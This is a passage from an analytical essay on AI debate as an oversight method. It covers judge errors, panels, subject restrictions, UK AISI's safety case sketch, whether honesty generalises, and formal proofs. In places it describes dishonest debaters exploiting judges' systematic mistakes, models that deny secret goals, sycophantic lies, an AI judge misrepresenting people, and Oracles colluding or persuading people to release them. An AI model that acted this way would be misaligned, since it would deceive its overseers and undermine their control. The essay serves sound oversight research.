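| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

On code, the critic raised one judge's score by 14 points and made no reliable difference to the other two judges' scores. A designer who had tested the critic with only some of these judges might have approved or excluded programming as a safe subject, depending on which judges they chose.

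The general gap in ability doesn't explain the results on code either. In each of the first two rows, the debater solves about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge, yet only one judge benefits. The results follow the more specific gap mentioned earlier, between the critic's and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because a model can be good at writing programs but bad at spotting bugs in someone else's. The explanation is promising, but with only five pairings it is still a hypothesis.

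Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right answers, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it. But the critics could agree with the answer, and nobody had trained them to win. The experiment therefore measures how much honest criticism helps, and a critic that had learned to exploit the judge could produce worse results than the zeros in the table.

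### Persuasion without an opponent

Some of the most alarming evidence about human judges comes from studies that did not use debate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This shows that a debater may have great power over a judge if the opponent fails to answer, but not how often the judge will be wrong. There is no correct answer to whether someone should donate, so a successful appeal needn't be misleading. In a debate, the other side would also have an equally strong AI system. If both become more persuasive, the judge's accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether persuasive skill helps the honest side more.

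In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the same model misled 18 of 41 people when it argued alone (consultancy) and 4 of 38 when it argued against itself (debate). The people who questioned the lone consultant also became more confident, from 57.4 to 73.4 on a scale of 100, but not more accurate. The formats differ in other ways, since judges could question the consultant but only read the debate. Even so, one-sided persuasion alone is a poor basis for estimating the risk of debate.

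But if an AI system found an argument that an equally capable opponent couldn't answer, the debate would in effect be one-sided, and the results on persuasion would be a valid reason for concern.

### Improving the judge instead

If mistakes depend more on the judge than on the subject, it may be better to improve judging than to restrict subjects. Designers could use panels, select judges more carefully, train them or give them better instructions. Irving and colleagues raised the possibility of better judging in their 2018 proposal. Its advantage over restricting subjects is that it needn't reduce the range of questions that can be debated.

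Panels work well when each member is right more often than not and the members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges vote independently, each with probability *p* of being right. The majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each of three judges is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 87% of the time. But adding judges lowers accuracy when each is right less than half the time. People with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time after a debate, and at that rate a majority of three is right about 41% of the time and a majority of seven about 37%.

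Carro and colleagues found much the same pattern. They sorted people who had separately judged the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. But groups where most members held a true general belief reached 83.3%, while those where most held a false one reached 41.7%. A panel is therefore least useful on topics where a misconception is common, which are the topics a subject restriction would exclude.

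When people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes after reading it, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Requiring panels of three copies of one AI model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not it was right.

When seven judges were drawn from a pool of different models and assigned different backgrounds, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The panels differed in both models and backgrounds, so we can't tell which difference helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the AI panels.

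Screening judges is difficult. The best judges on supersonic aircraft were people who already had a true belief about them, but a designer can't select those people without knowing the truth, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows it. A designer could instead screen judges by confidence, which is easier to observe. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. But the confident group gave only 27.6% of the verdicts, so this screening would discard most verdicts, and a quarter of those it kept would still be wrong.

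There is less evidence on training and instructions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that judging debates may be unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions directly, in which case practice could help. Elasky and colleagues found that prompt wording mattered a good deal. In their first code pairing, the critic's benefit was 14.0 points with the main prompts and 7.3 with simpler ones. Their results also suggest trying an instruction to check what the critic says before relying on it. Still, OpenAI's 2019 debates suggest that even good judges need other protections.

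### Which predictor is best

The best predictor so far of whether a person will be misled is a false belief that bears directly on the question. Such beliefs account for the 26-point difference after debate in the Carro experiment, a much larger effect than anyone has shown for the topic itself. For AI judges, the most promising predictor is whether the opponent is better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, more so than the broader gap in ability. In the Carro experiments, debate helped people but hurt a small AI model, although the model was much weaker than the debaters and the people presumably were too.

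These comparisons are rough because the studies measure different things. Some report macro-F1 and others accuracy, and some measure the gain over consultancy while others measure the gain over what the judge believed before. The studies also used different debaters, and some gave them sources or passages that the judge couldn't see. These figures therefore don't support ranking COVID-19, computer programs and black holes by how easily judges are misled about them.

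A fair test would have the same debaters argue very different subjects before the same kinds of judges, without changing anyone's beliefs. It would then compare how much of the error the subject and the beliefs each predict. If most people share a false belief about a subject, the subject and the belief will predict the same mistakes.

A question's subject has a practical advantage over the other predictors because a designer can identify it before the debate starts, without knowing which of the judge's beliefs are false. Restricting debates by subject could therefore be useful even if subject only correlates with what actually misleads judges, provided the designer first tests real judges on questions from that subject whose answers are known.

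## Limiting which subjects may be debated

A subject restriction protects the judge by excluding questions the judge would probably get wrong. A crude version might allow debates about arithmetic and forbid debates about abortion. Debaters can still say anything they like about the questions that remain.

No single paper makes the whole case for limiting which subjects may be debated. Irving and colleagues suggested that it may be enough to know which questions people can judge, but only in one sentence in a list of remedies for biased judges. Researchers at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, later developed parts of the idea while working on other problems.

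Restricting subjects works only if judges' mistakes cluster in subjects that a designer can recognise, the designer can sort questions before anyone debates them, and debaters can't raise the forbidden subjects while debating permitted questions. Even then, the restriction may not be worth much unless people need answers to the permitted questions, or a system that learns to be honest about them stays honest about everything else.

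### Three ways to draw the line

The most obvious way to limit debates is to sort questions by topic. Buhl and colleagues, for example, allow questions about AI research but exclude value judgements. In the version UK AISI posted online, one permitted task is to decide how an AI agent that operates a computer should store information for reuse. A task like this would take human researchers 5 to 15 days. Anyone can apply a topic rule without first studying the judges, but the designer cares about whether judges get the answer right, and topic is only a stand-in for that.

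A designer can measure how often judges make mistakes by running test debates on questions with known answers, and then allow only the kinds of question on which judges do well. This takes many tests. If judges make no mistakes in *n* independent test debates, the designer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out error rates above about 3% takes a hundred debates without a mistake, and ruling out rates above about 1% takes three hundred.

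Testing also relies on a correct answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. A designer who tested physicists in 1880 would probably have marked this belief correct and approved physics as a safe subject.

The remaining option is to allow every question and let a debater argue that a question can't be settled. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a board game. Alice and Bob are debating who would win from a certain position, and they may play at most 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to decide. To test her claim, they play on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled within the limit, and if he can't,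 Alice was right that it would take too long.

Alice's plea of ignorance should succeed only if the part of the problem that is too long to examine would affect the answer. Professional games of Go, for example, rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. Those enormous games don't affect who wins under good play, so Bob can avoid them and force a result.

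This option rules out fewer questions than a ban on whole topics, but the judge still has to decide whether the plea is justified. A judge who is easily misled about vaccines may be just as easily misled into thinking the evidence on them is inconclusive. A false plea does less damage than a wrong answer because it only leaves the question unanswered, but a debater that expects to lose will have a reason to try it.

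Some newer debate rules withhold answers without needing the judge to accept a plea. In prover-estimator debate, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A question is unstable if small changes in those estimates would change the final answer. UK AISI describes the protocol as safe for all questions because it returns no answer to unstable ones. That safety also depends on other assumptions, including good human judgement.

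How many important questions this restriction excludes depends on how many are unstable, which nobody has measured. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, but it handles the same class of sufficiently stable problems. The paper also includes a proof that the new protocol is optimal, in a formal sense, unless designers assume more about the structure of human judgements. Better rules alone may therefore not be enough to cover the excluded questions.

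### The questions OpenAI chose

When Barnes and colleagues ran their human debates at OpenAI, they drew up six criteria for a good question:

- Clever, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.
- The experimenters understand the problem fairly well.
- No simple argument settles it at once.
- It doesn't need much formal mathematical working.
- The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because they have seen what happens.
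- Anyone who understands the problem can see that one answer is clearly right.

These criteria are for finding where debate fails, so a designer who wants safe debates would reverse some of them. The first, for example, selects the questions that a subject restriction should remove. The fourth excludes formal mathematics because the researchers wanted to study fuzzier reasoning and were "fairly confident that debate will work fine" in mathematics. A subject restriction would allow formal mathematics because of that confidence.

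That confidence was a prediction about formal mathematics, in which each step follows fixed rules. It doesn't necessarily extend to debates in ordinary prose about mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters on such problems in 2026, think debaters will learn to hack the judge unless designers also restrict what they can say.

The last two criteria are more useful for deciding what to allow. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs that can walk down stairs. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues don't expect debate to work when a debater can say only that the evidence shows something, but can't explain why. This could exclude a good deal of science, since a doctor may know from trials that a drug works long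 before anyone knows how.

Other questions turned out to have more than one reasonable answer. While constructing the dishonest side's case, the researchers realised that the wording was vague and the supposedly wrong answer was defensible. This suggests that designers can easily test a question before allowing it, by asking someone to argue for the other answer as well as they can.

### What a restriction can achieve

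These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose people want answers to 1,000 questions: 400 about mathematics, 300 about the content of documents and 300 about contested matters such as drug policy. Judges get 2% of the mathematics questions wrong, 10% of the document questions and 30% of the contested ones.

| Questions allowed | Coverage | Expected mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
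| All | 100% | 128 | 12.8% |
| Mathematics and reading | 70% | 38 | 5.4% |
| Mathematics only | 40% | 8 | 2.0% |
| Mathematics, plus 5% of the contested questions by accident | 41.5% | 12.5 | 3.0% |

Allowing only mathematics removes 120 of the 128 mistakes but also 600 of the questions. If slightly careless sorting lets 15 contested questions through, the error rate rises by half. Those 15 make up less than 4% of the questions allowed but cause more than a third of the remaining mistakes.

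All of the benefit comes from the assumed differences between subjects, and the evidence that such large differences exist is still thin.

Sorting questions by subject is also harder than the table suggests, because many belong to more than one. For example, answering "How many people would lose money under this tax?" requires calculation, but also a decision about whether to count people who pay more tax and then receive better public services, which is partly a matter of opinion.

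Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Searching an AI system for dangerous behaviour involves fuzzy judgements even if a program runs thousands of tests, because someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the tests and what a suspicious result means. A designer who approves the task as crisp because it consists of running tests also approves these decisions.

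The main concern is questions on which human judgement is consistently wrong, and a designer may find it hard to identify these by subject. Fuzziness alone isn't a good reason to exclude a question. People can reliably see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state a precise rule for recognising one.

### Debaters who look for the judge's weak points

Debaters can bring an excluded subject into a debate about an allowed one. If the question is which of two tests catches more deceptive AI systems, a debater might argue that one system's half-truths don't count as deception. This turns a question about counting into one about ethics. A ban on ethical questions doesn't help unless someone also applies it to the smaller questions that arise during the debate.

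This is why a judge's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a judge gets only 1% of small questions wrong, but a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any one of 50. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge gets at least one of the 50 wrong is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Even if the judge gets 99% of small questions right, a debater who knew which ones the judge gets wrong could win about 39% of the time by steering the debate toward them. This is a worst case, since an honest opponent may be able to prevent the steering, but it shows that high average accuracy on small questions guarantees little about the outcome of a debate.

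The handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the same effect on a small scale. The dishonest program's successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, but when the judge saw random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly randomly across the digits. A designer who tested only with random pixels would therefore have had little reason to exclude 8s and 9s.

The presentation of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists this as an unsolved problem: debaters may take advantage of questions that judges systematically get wrong. Irving returned to it in 2025 in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post starts from the assumption that human judges make few mistakes but that nobody knows where they are. In symbols,

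Pr(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ *ε*, when *x* is drawn from *μ*

Here *H*(*x*) is the human's answer to a small question *x*, *μ* describes how often each question comes up, and *ε* is the largest share of mistakes the designer is willing to assume.

The proposed rule lets Bob, who is arguing that Alice's claim is false, choose a set of questions and replace the human judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. The set may contain at most a share *ε* of all questions, weighted by how often they come up. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob replaces. Such an argument would also hold up despite the judge's real mistakes, if they affect no more than the same share of questions.

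If *ε* is 1% and there are 10,000 equally common questions, Bob could replace 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single human judgement, Bob can reverse it and win even if Alice is right. She needs several independent reasons, so that Bob can't undermine them all with 100 replacements. The rule therefore makes lying harder, but it also prevents some true answers from winning.

A reader objected that the drawback could be enormous. The few human judgements that bear on any one question may be such a tiny fraction of the judgements on all possible questions that Bob can replace every one of them. Restricting the subject might help. If *μ* covers everything that people ask, the 1% of judgements that Bob can replace could include all those about AI research. If *μ* covers only AI research, Bob has to leave 99% of those judgements alone, although he could still replace all those that bear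 on one narrow question.

Deciding which questions *μ* should describe is also difficult. People might be right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily encounter, but trained debaters might steer them towards strange questions, almost all of which fall within the other 1%. A designer can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but still has to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

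Choosing *ε* has the same problem, since many of the questions have no known answers to check against. One reply under the post suggests comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another option is to raise *ε* until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. That would show roughly how much protection the judge can have while the system remains useful, but not whether that is enough.

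The rule also needs a practical way to record Bob's choices, because the list of questions would be too long to write down. The post proposes making a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question as it arises. The designer can use a random sample to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post offers no firm solution to this problem.

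### The 2025 safety case sketch

UK AISI's safety case sketch shows where a subject restriction would fit into an argument that a real system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system won't cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. In the sketch, an AI company uses an AI agent for research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and developers reset the data centre after each task.

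The argument compares debate with *M*, an ideal but impractical procedure in which a judge would assess every line of argument instead of just one. If debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and *M* is nearly always right, then the agent will be right most of the time. The remaining mistakes must then be too few to add up to a disaster.

The second of these conditions depends on human judgement. UK AISI expects random mistakes to cancel out over the course of training, but systematic ones won't, because a debater can learn to exploit them. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". Restricting debates to AI research narrows that distribution. UK AISI hopes that moral and emotional biases will be less common in that field, but still expects errors of reasoning.

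An AI model that imitates people would do most of the judging, which could add errors of its own. Even if the people are reliable, the model might misrepresent them, and it might do so deliberately to help the system in training. UK AISI thinks designers could guard against this by showing that the model isn't capable of such a scheme, since it needn't be more intelligent than a person.

Researchers could run trial debates to show that the human judges are reliable. In mathematics, they can compare the verdicts with the correct answers, but the sketch acknowledges that good results there may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects, researchers can look for known biases and ask whether the verdicts seem reasonable, but they could still miss biases nobody has thought of. They would also have to decide how much error is acceptable.

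UK AISI expects good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish, and doesn't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. One proposed improvement is to let debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. This would restrict the subject of each step of a debate, where debaters can get around a ban on topics, as well as the subject of the opening question. But a dishonest debater might also block a claim that people would judge correctly.

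### Does honesty carry over to other subjects?

Limiting debates to a few subjects would be much less of a drawback if training a system on mathematics also made it honest about politics. Designers could then train the system on subjects where judges are reliable and use it on any subject. Some recent experiments are encouraging, but they mostly measure abilities other than honesty.

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems and received a reward when a program confirmed its final answer. Another answered open-ended requests and received scores from a model trained to predict human preferences. The table shows the results on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard).

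| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with preference scores | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved programming as much as training on conversation did, but it improved conversation much less. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, still didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests.

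These results suggest that skill carries over easily between subjects with checkable answers and only partly to open-ended ones. They provide little evidence about honesty, because the conversation scores measure which answers an AI judge prefers, and the judge may prefer one that is pleasant but false.

Skill at debating may carry over in a similar way. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics to make better use of debate, then tested them on other subjects, such as common-sense reasoning. After one round of debate, their average accuracy was up to 73.8%, compared with 70.7% for models trained by a standard method. The researchers suggest that open-ended writing may need its own debate training. The study measured whether debate produced better answers, so it doesn't show how the models would behave if they could win by misleading a judge.

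*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on honesty. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. They then gave both the original and trained models goals to keep secret, such as getting a user to reveal an email address. The original model always denied having a secret goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and made very few false confessions.

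This is a large jump from school questions to secret goals. But the researchers had put those goals into the model's instructions, so they could check every confession. A model might not recognise or admit a goal it had acquired by accident. The training made the model more honest under questioning, but it made no significant difference to how often the model deceived users by carrying out its secret goal.

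Other evidence suggests that sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, differ from ordinary falsehoods. A debater that panders to a judge is telling much the same kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise truth and falsehood from the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies.

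Probes trained on every kind of example together did detect sycophantic lies, so the models did encode the information. The difference between sycophancy and other falsehoods was also smaller in models before the later training that turns them into assistants. This suggests that training can separate the two, though the study tested what a probe can detect, not whether honest behaviour carries over.

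Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that even perfect feedback on checkable questions can't guarantee honesty on the rest. In their example, the developers of an AI weather reporter have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not of sunshine. One possible system always reports what it believes, and another always gives the answer the developers would rate as true. On questions the developers can check perfectly, the two systems give the same answers, so training that scores only answers would score the honest one no higher. They may give different answers about sunshine, which the developers can't check.

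The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest system, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is. Training might usually produce the honest system, perhaps because it is simpler. The theorem applies only to training that depends on behaviour, so methods that examine a model's internal workings might do better. Adding an opponent through debate isn't enough to avoid the problem, because the reward still depends on what the judge accepts.

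Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers can't directly measure whether a model's honesty has carried over to a question if they can't tell whether its answer is right. They suggest testing for honesty on questions that experts can check but ordinary judges can't, or on finished research that the model hasn't seen. These tests would be more informative than further results on mathematics, but they wouldn't show whether honesty carries over to questions that even the best experts can't check.

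### What happens to the excluded questions

The main objection to restricting subjects is that it excludes the questions people most need help with, since judges tend to be most reliable on subjects where people can already check the answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results on mathematics may not apply to the tasks most relevant to supervising advanced AI, which involve value judgements, unclear standards or outputs that people find hard to evaluate.

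One reply is that a limited system could still do valuable work. UK AISI suggests that early advanced systems, used under careful conditions, could help with the research needed to make later, more dangerous systems safe. That research wouldn't require them to answer moral questions. But a year later Buhl and Pfau, who worked on the sketch, joined Bowkis and others in arguing that safety research also involves many questions that people judge badly.

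*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory may make all ten wrong. Suppose the theory has a 20% chance of being false, and each paper is wrong if the theory is false and right otherwise. The chance that all ten are wrong is then 20%. Someone who treated the papers as independent would put it at 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, and banning debates about value judgements would not prevent this mistake.

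A second reply is to let people ask difficult questions but have judges answer only easy ones. UK AISI describes the general aim of such methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. A debate about whether an AI system is safe might come down to whether a particular test was run correctly. But it might also come down to how well that test predicts the system's behaviour in the real world, and experts may disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They don't know how often this is true in safety research, and they point out that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

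Designers could also limit debates to factual questions and leave value judgements to people. If a city is deciding whether to ban cars from its centre, AI systems could debate how many road deaths the ban would prevent, and residents could decide whether that is worth the inconvenience. However, whoever chooses the factual questions can still influence the decision. If the debates cover road deaths but not lost trade, accurate answers may still mislead residents, just as a debater can by revealing only the favourable facts.

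Irving and colleagues took a more experimental approach to moral questions. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal games about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but recognised that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions. They suggested choosing a subject on which people tend to be biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. If so, a designer would have some reason to allow the subject instead of excluding it permanently.

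Finally, someone may still have to answer the excluded questions. In the invented example, allowing only mathematics reduced the expected number of mistakes from 128 to 8. If people then answer the other 600 questions without debate and get 35% of them wrong, they will make 210 more mistakes, for a total of 218. That is more than the original 128, even though the debates themselves became more reliable. The restriction would do more good if people left the excluded questions open or had a better way to answer them.

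## Requiring fixed or formally checkable answers

A designer can restrict what counts as an answer instead of excluding a subject. Suppose a town asks whether lorries can safely cross an old bridge. The designer could make the debaters choose "safe" or "unsafe", commit to an answer before the debate starts, give the heaviest safe load in tonnes, or supply a proof that a computer can check.

| Form of answer | What a misleading debater loses | What it can still do |
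|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | Vague answers that nobody can refute | Argue freely for the wrong option |
| Answer fixed in advance | Switching to whichever answer becomes easiest to defend | Argue freely for the answer it chose |
| Single number | Hiding an error behind words like "strong enough" | Argue freely for the wrong number |
| Machine-checked proof | Persuading anyone that an invalid proof is valid | Prove something other than what the town asked |

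Requiring debaters to choose from a list, commit to an answer early or give a number restricts only their answers. A debater who has to argue that a bridge is safe can still spend the whole debate on its famous designer and its hundred years without an accident. A machine-checked proof is different because the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument.

### Choosing from a list

The idea of limiting an AI system to a short list of answers predates AI debate. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an AI that can only answer questions, which they call an Oracle. They worried that a very capable Oracle could write a message that persuades people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" therefore picks from a list of answers that the designers already consider safe. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no, and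 neither answer is likely to persuade anyone to release it.

A list like this protects people from a manipulative message, but a wrong "yes" is still wrong. To encourage correct answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke base the reward on what happens afterwards. If the Oracle has to name the company whose shares will do best next week, the designers wait a week and see how its choice ranked:

reward = (number of options − rank of the choice) ÷ (number of options − 1)

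With ten companies, the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The Oracle cannot argue that its company deserved a higher rank.

Debate loses much of this protection because the debaters explain themselves to the judge who decides their reward. The fixed list of answers helps more after training, when the system can answer without a debate and users see only the option it picked. But by then the system may have learned to pick the option it could defend best instead of the correct one.

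Short answers can also add up to a long message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to five bits, enough to choose among 32 options, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers could ask two Oracles for five bits each. If they reward the Oracles only after both have answered, the Oracles could cooperate on a ten-bit message that nobody has checked for safety. To prevent this, the designers have to settle the first Oracle's reward before running the second.

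### Fixing the answer before the debate

Irving and colleagues also used their 2018 digit experiment, in which two programs revealed bright pixels to a judge, to measure how much an early commitment helps. They ran it with four pixels and with six. The judge identified the digit 48.2% of the time from four random bright pixels and 59.4% from six.

In the version with a commitment, the dishonest program named a wrong digit before either program revealed a pixel, and the judge decided which of the two claimed digits was more likely. In the version without a commitment, the judge chose from all ten digits, and the dishonest program won if the choice was wrong. The table shows how often the honest program won.

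| Pixels | Who moves first | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest program | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest program | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest program | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest program | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment raised the honest program's average by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and by 14.5 with six. It also made the order of play matter less. With four pixels, moving second gave the honest program an advantage of 17.4 points without commitment and 2.9 with it. Order probably matters more without commitment because the dishonest program can use the last move to support whichever of the nine wrong digits then looks most plausible.

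Part of the improvement comes from giving the judge a shorter list of possible answers. Suppose the digit is a 5, and the judge ranks 3 as most likely, then 5, then 8. If the dishonest program has committed to 8, the honest program wins because the judge ranks 5 above 8. Without a commitment, the judge picks 3 and the dishonest program wins. The experiment changed both rules at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

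Both programs chose their moves by search and were not trained to debate. They searched 10,000 possible continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so the results approximate perfect play. With commitment, the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and averaged three runs of each to reduce noise. Without this averaging, the honest program won slightly less often, 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

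Most of the lies that still worked claimed an 8 or a 9, probably because the programs could reveal only nonzero (bright) pixels. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Most of the strokes in a 5 also appear in an 8, so its bright pixels don't rule out an 8. A dark pixel at the lower left, where an 8 has a stroke and a 5 doesn't, would have been much better evidence. Commitment couldn't solve this problem, because it identified the lie to refute but didn't let the honest program reveal dark pixels, its best evidence.

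When debaters can talk, committing to an answer also forces a dishonest debater to keep its lies consistent. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice says that a small rectangle in a hidden photograph contains a cat's green eye. Bob has committed to a dog, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else. When people played this game at OpenAI, Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie is hard work for a person, though it may be much easier for an AI system.

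### A number that has to add up

A false number is off by a definite amount, and for some questions the opponent can trace the error to a single mistake. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Under the halving method described earlier, she must split her total between two parts of the range, and Bob chooses which part to examine next.

| Range | Alice's claim | True counts | Bob challenges |
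|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 up to 88, 3 above | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 up to 94, 1 above | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 up to 91, 0 above | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 up to 90, 1 above | 1 and 0 | 91 |

After six splits, Alice has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13, so Alice loses. Dividing the total differently wouldn't have helped her, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. If she had claimed 14 primes up to 50 and 12 above, both counts would have been wrong and Bob could have challenged either.

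This works because the parts have to add up to the whole and anyone can check the last step. Asking for a number doesn't guarantee either of these properties. For example, if the question is how many jobs a new tax will destroy, Alice can answer 26,000 and defend the figure with any argument she likes.

Averages can be split similarly, but Irving and colleagues point out that this makes even simple statistics slow to debate. The judge would have to understand which records belong to each part, and the debaters would have to calculate an average for every part they discuss.

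Random processes create a more serious problem. Suppose Alice has to describe a typical series of 100 coin tosses and claims that every toss came up heads. Each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob can't point to a false step, but the chance of 100 heads is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Bob could expose this trick by counting the heads. In a complicated simulation, such as a weather forecast, he may have no simple count that would reveal it.

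If the true figure will eventually become known, designers may not need a judge. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a second design, the counterfactual Oracle, which is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer. On those occasions, an automatic system scores the answer *o* once the true figure *F* is known, for example by −(*F* − *o*)². The Oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it has no incentive to make them persuasive.

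Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this in a simulation where the Oracle predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions, but not when they were public, because public predictions changed the profits. For example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the Oracle predicted 6. The larger limitation is that the true figure has to become known, and debate is meant for questions where the true answer may not.

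### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, the user writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, earlier steps or results that already have proofs.

Rhetoric has no effect on Lean's check of a proof. A human judge may accept a bad argument because the debater sounds confident or because the judge already believes the conclusion, but Lean only applies its rules to the formal text. Comments in the file that praise the argument don't change the result. Length also matters much less than it does for a person, since Lean checks the ten-thousandth step as strictly as the first. These advantages apply only to complete proofs. A formal argument with gaps can still be too long for anyone to find the mistake.

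The proof also has to be free of shortcuts. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) count a proof as valid only if it contains no "sorry" and no added axioms. The checker could also contain a bug, but its core is small enough for experts to examine.

If a debater supplies a complete proof, a program can check it in place of the judge, so nobody needs to debate whether the formal statement is true.

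### How far formal proof reaches

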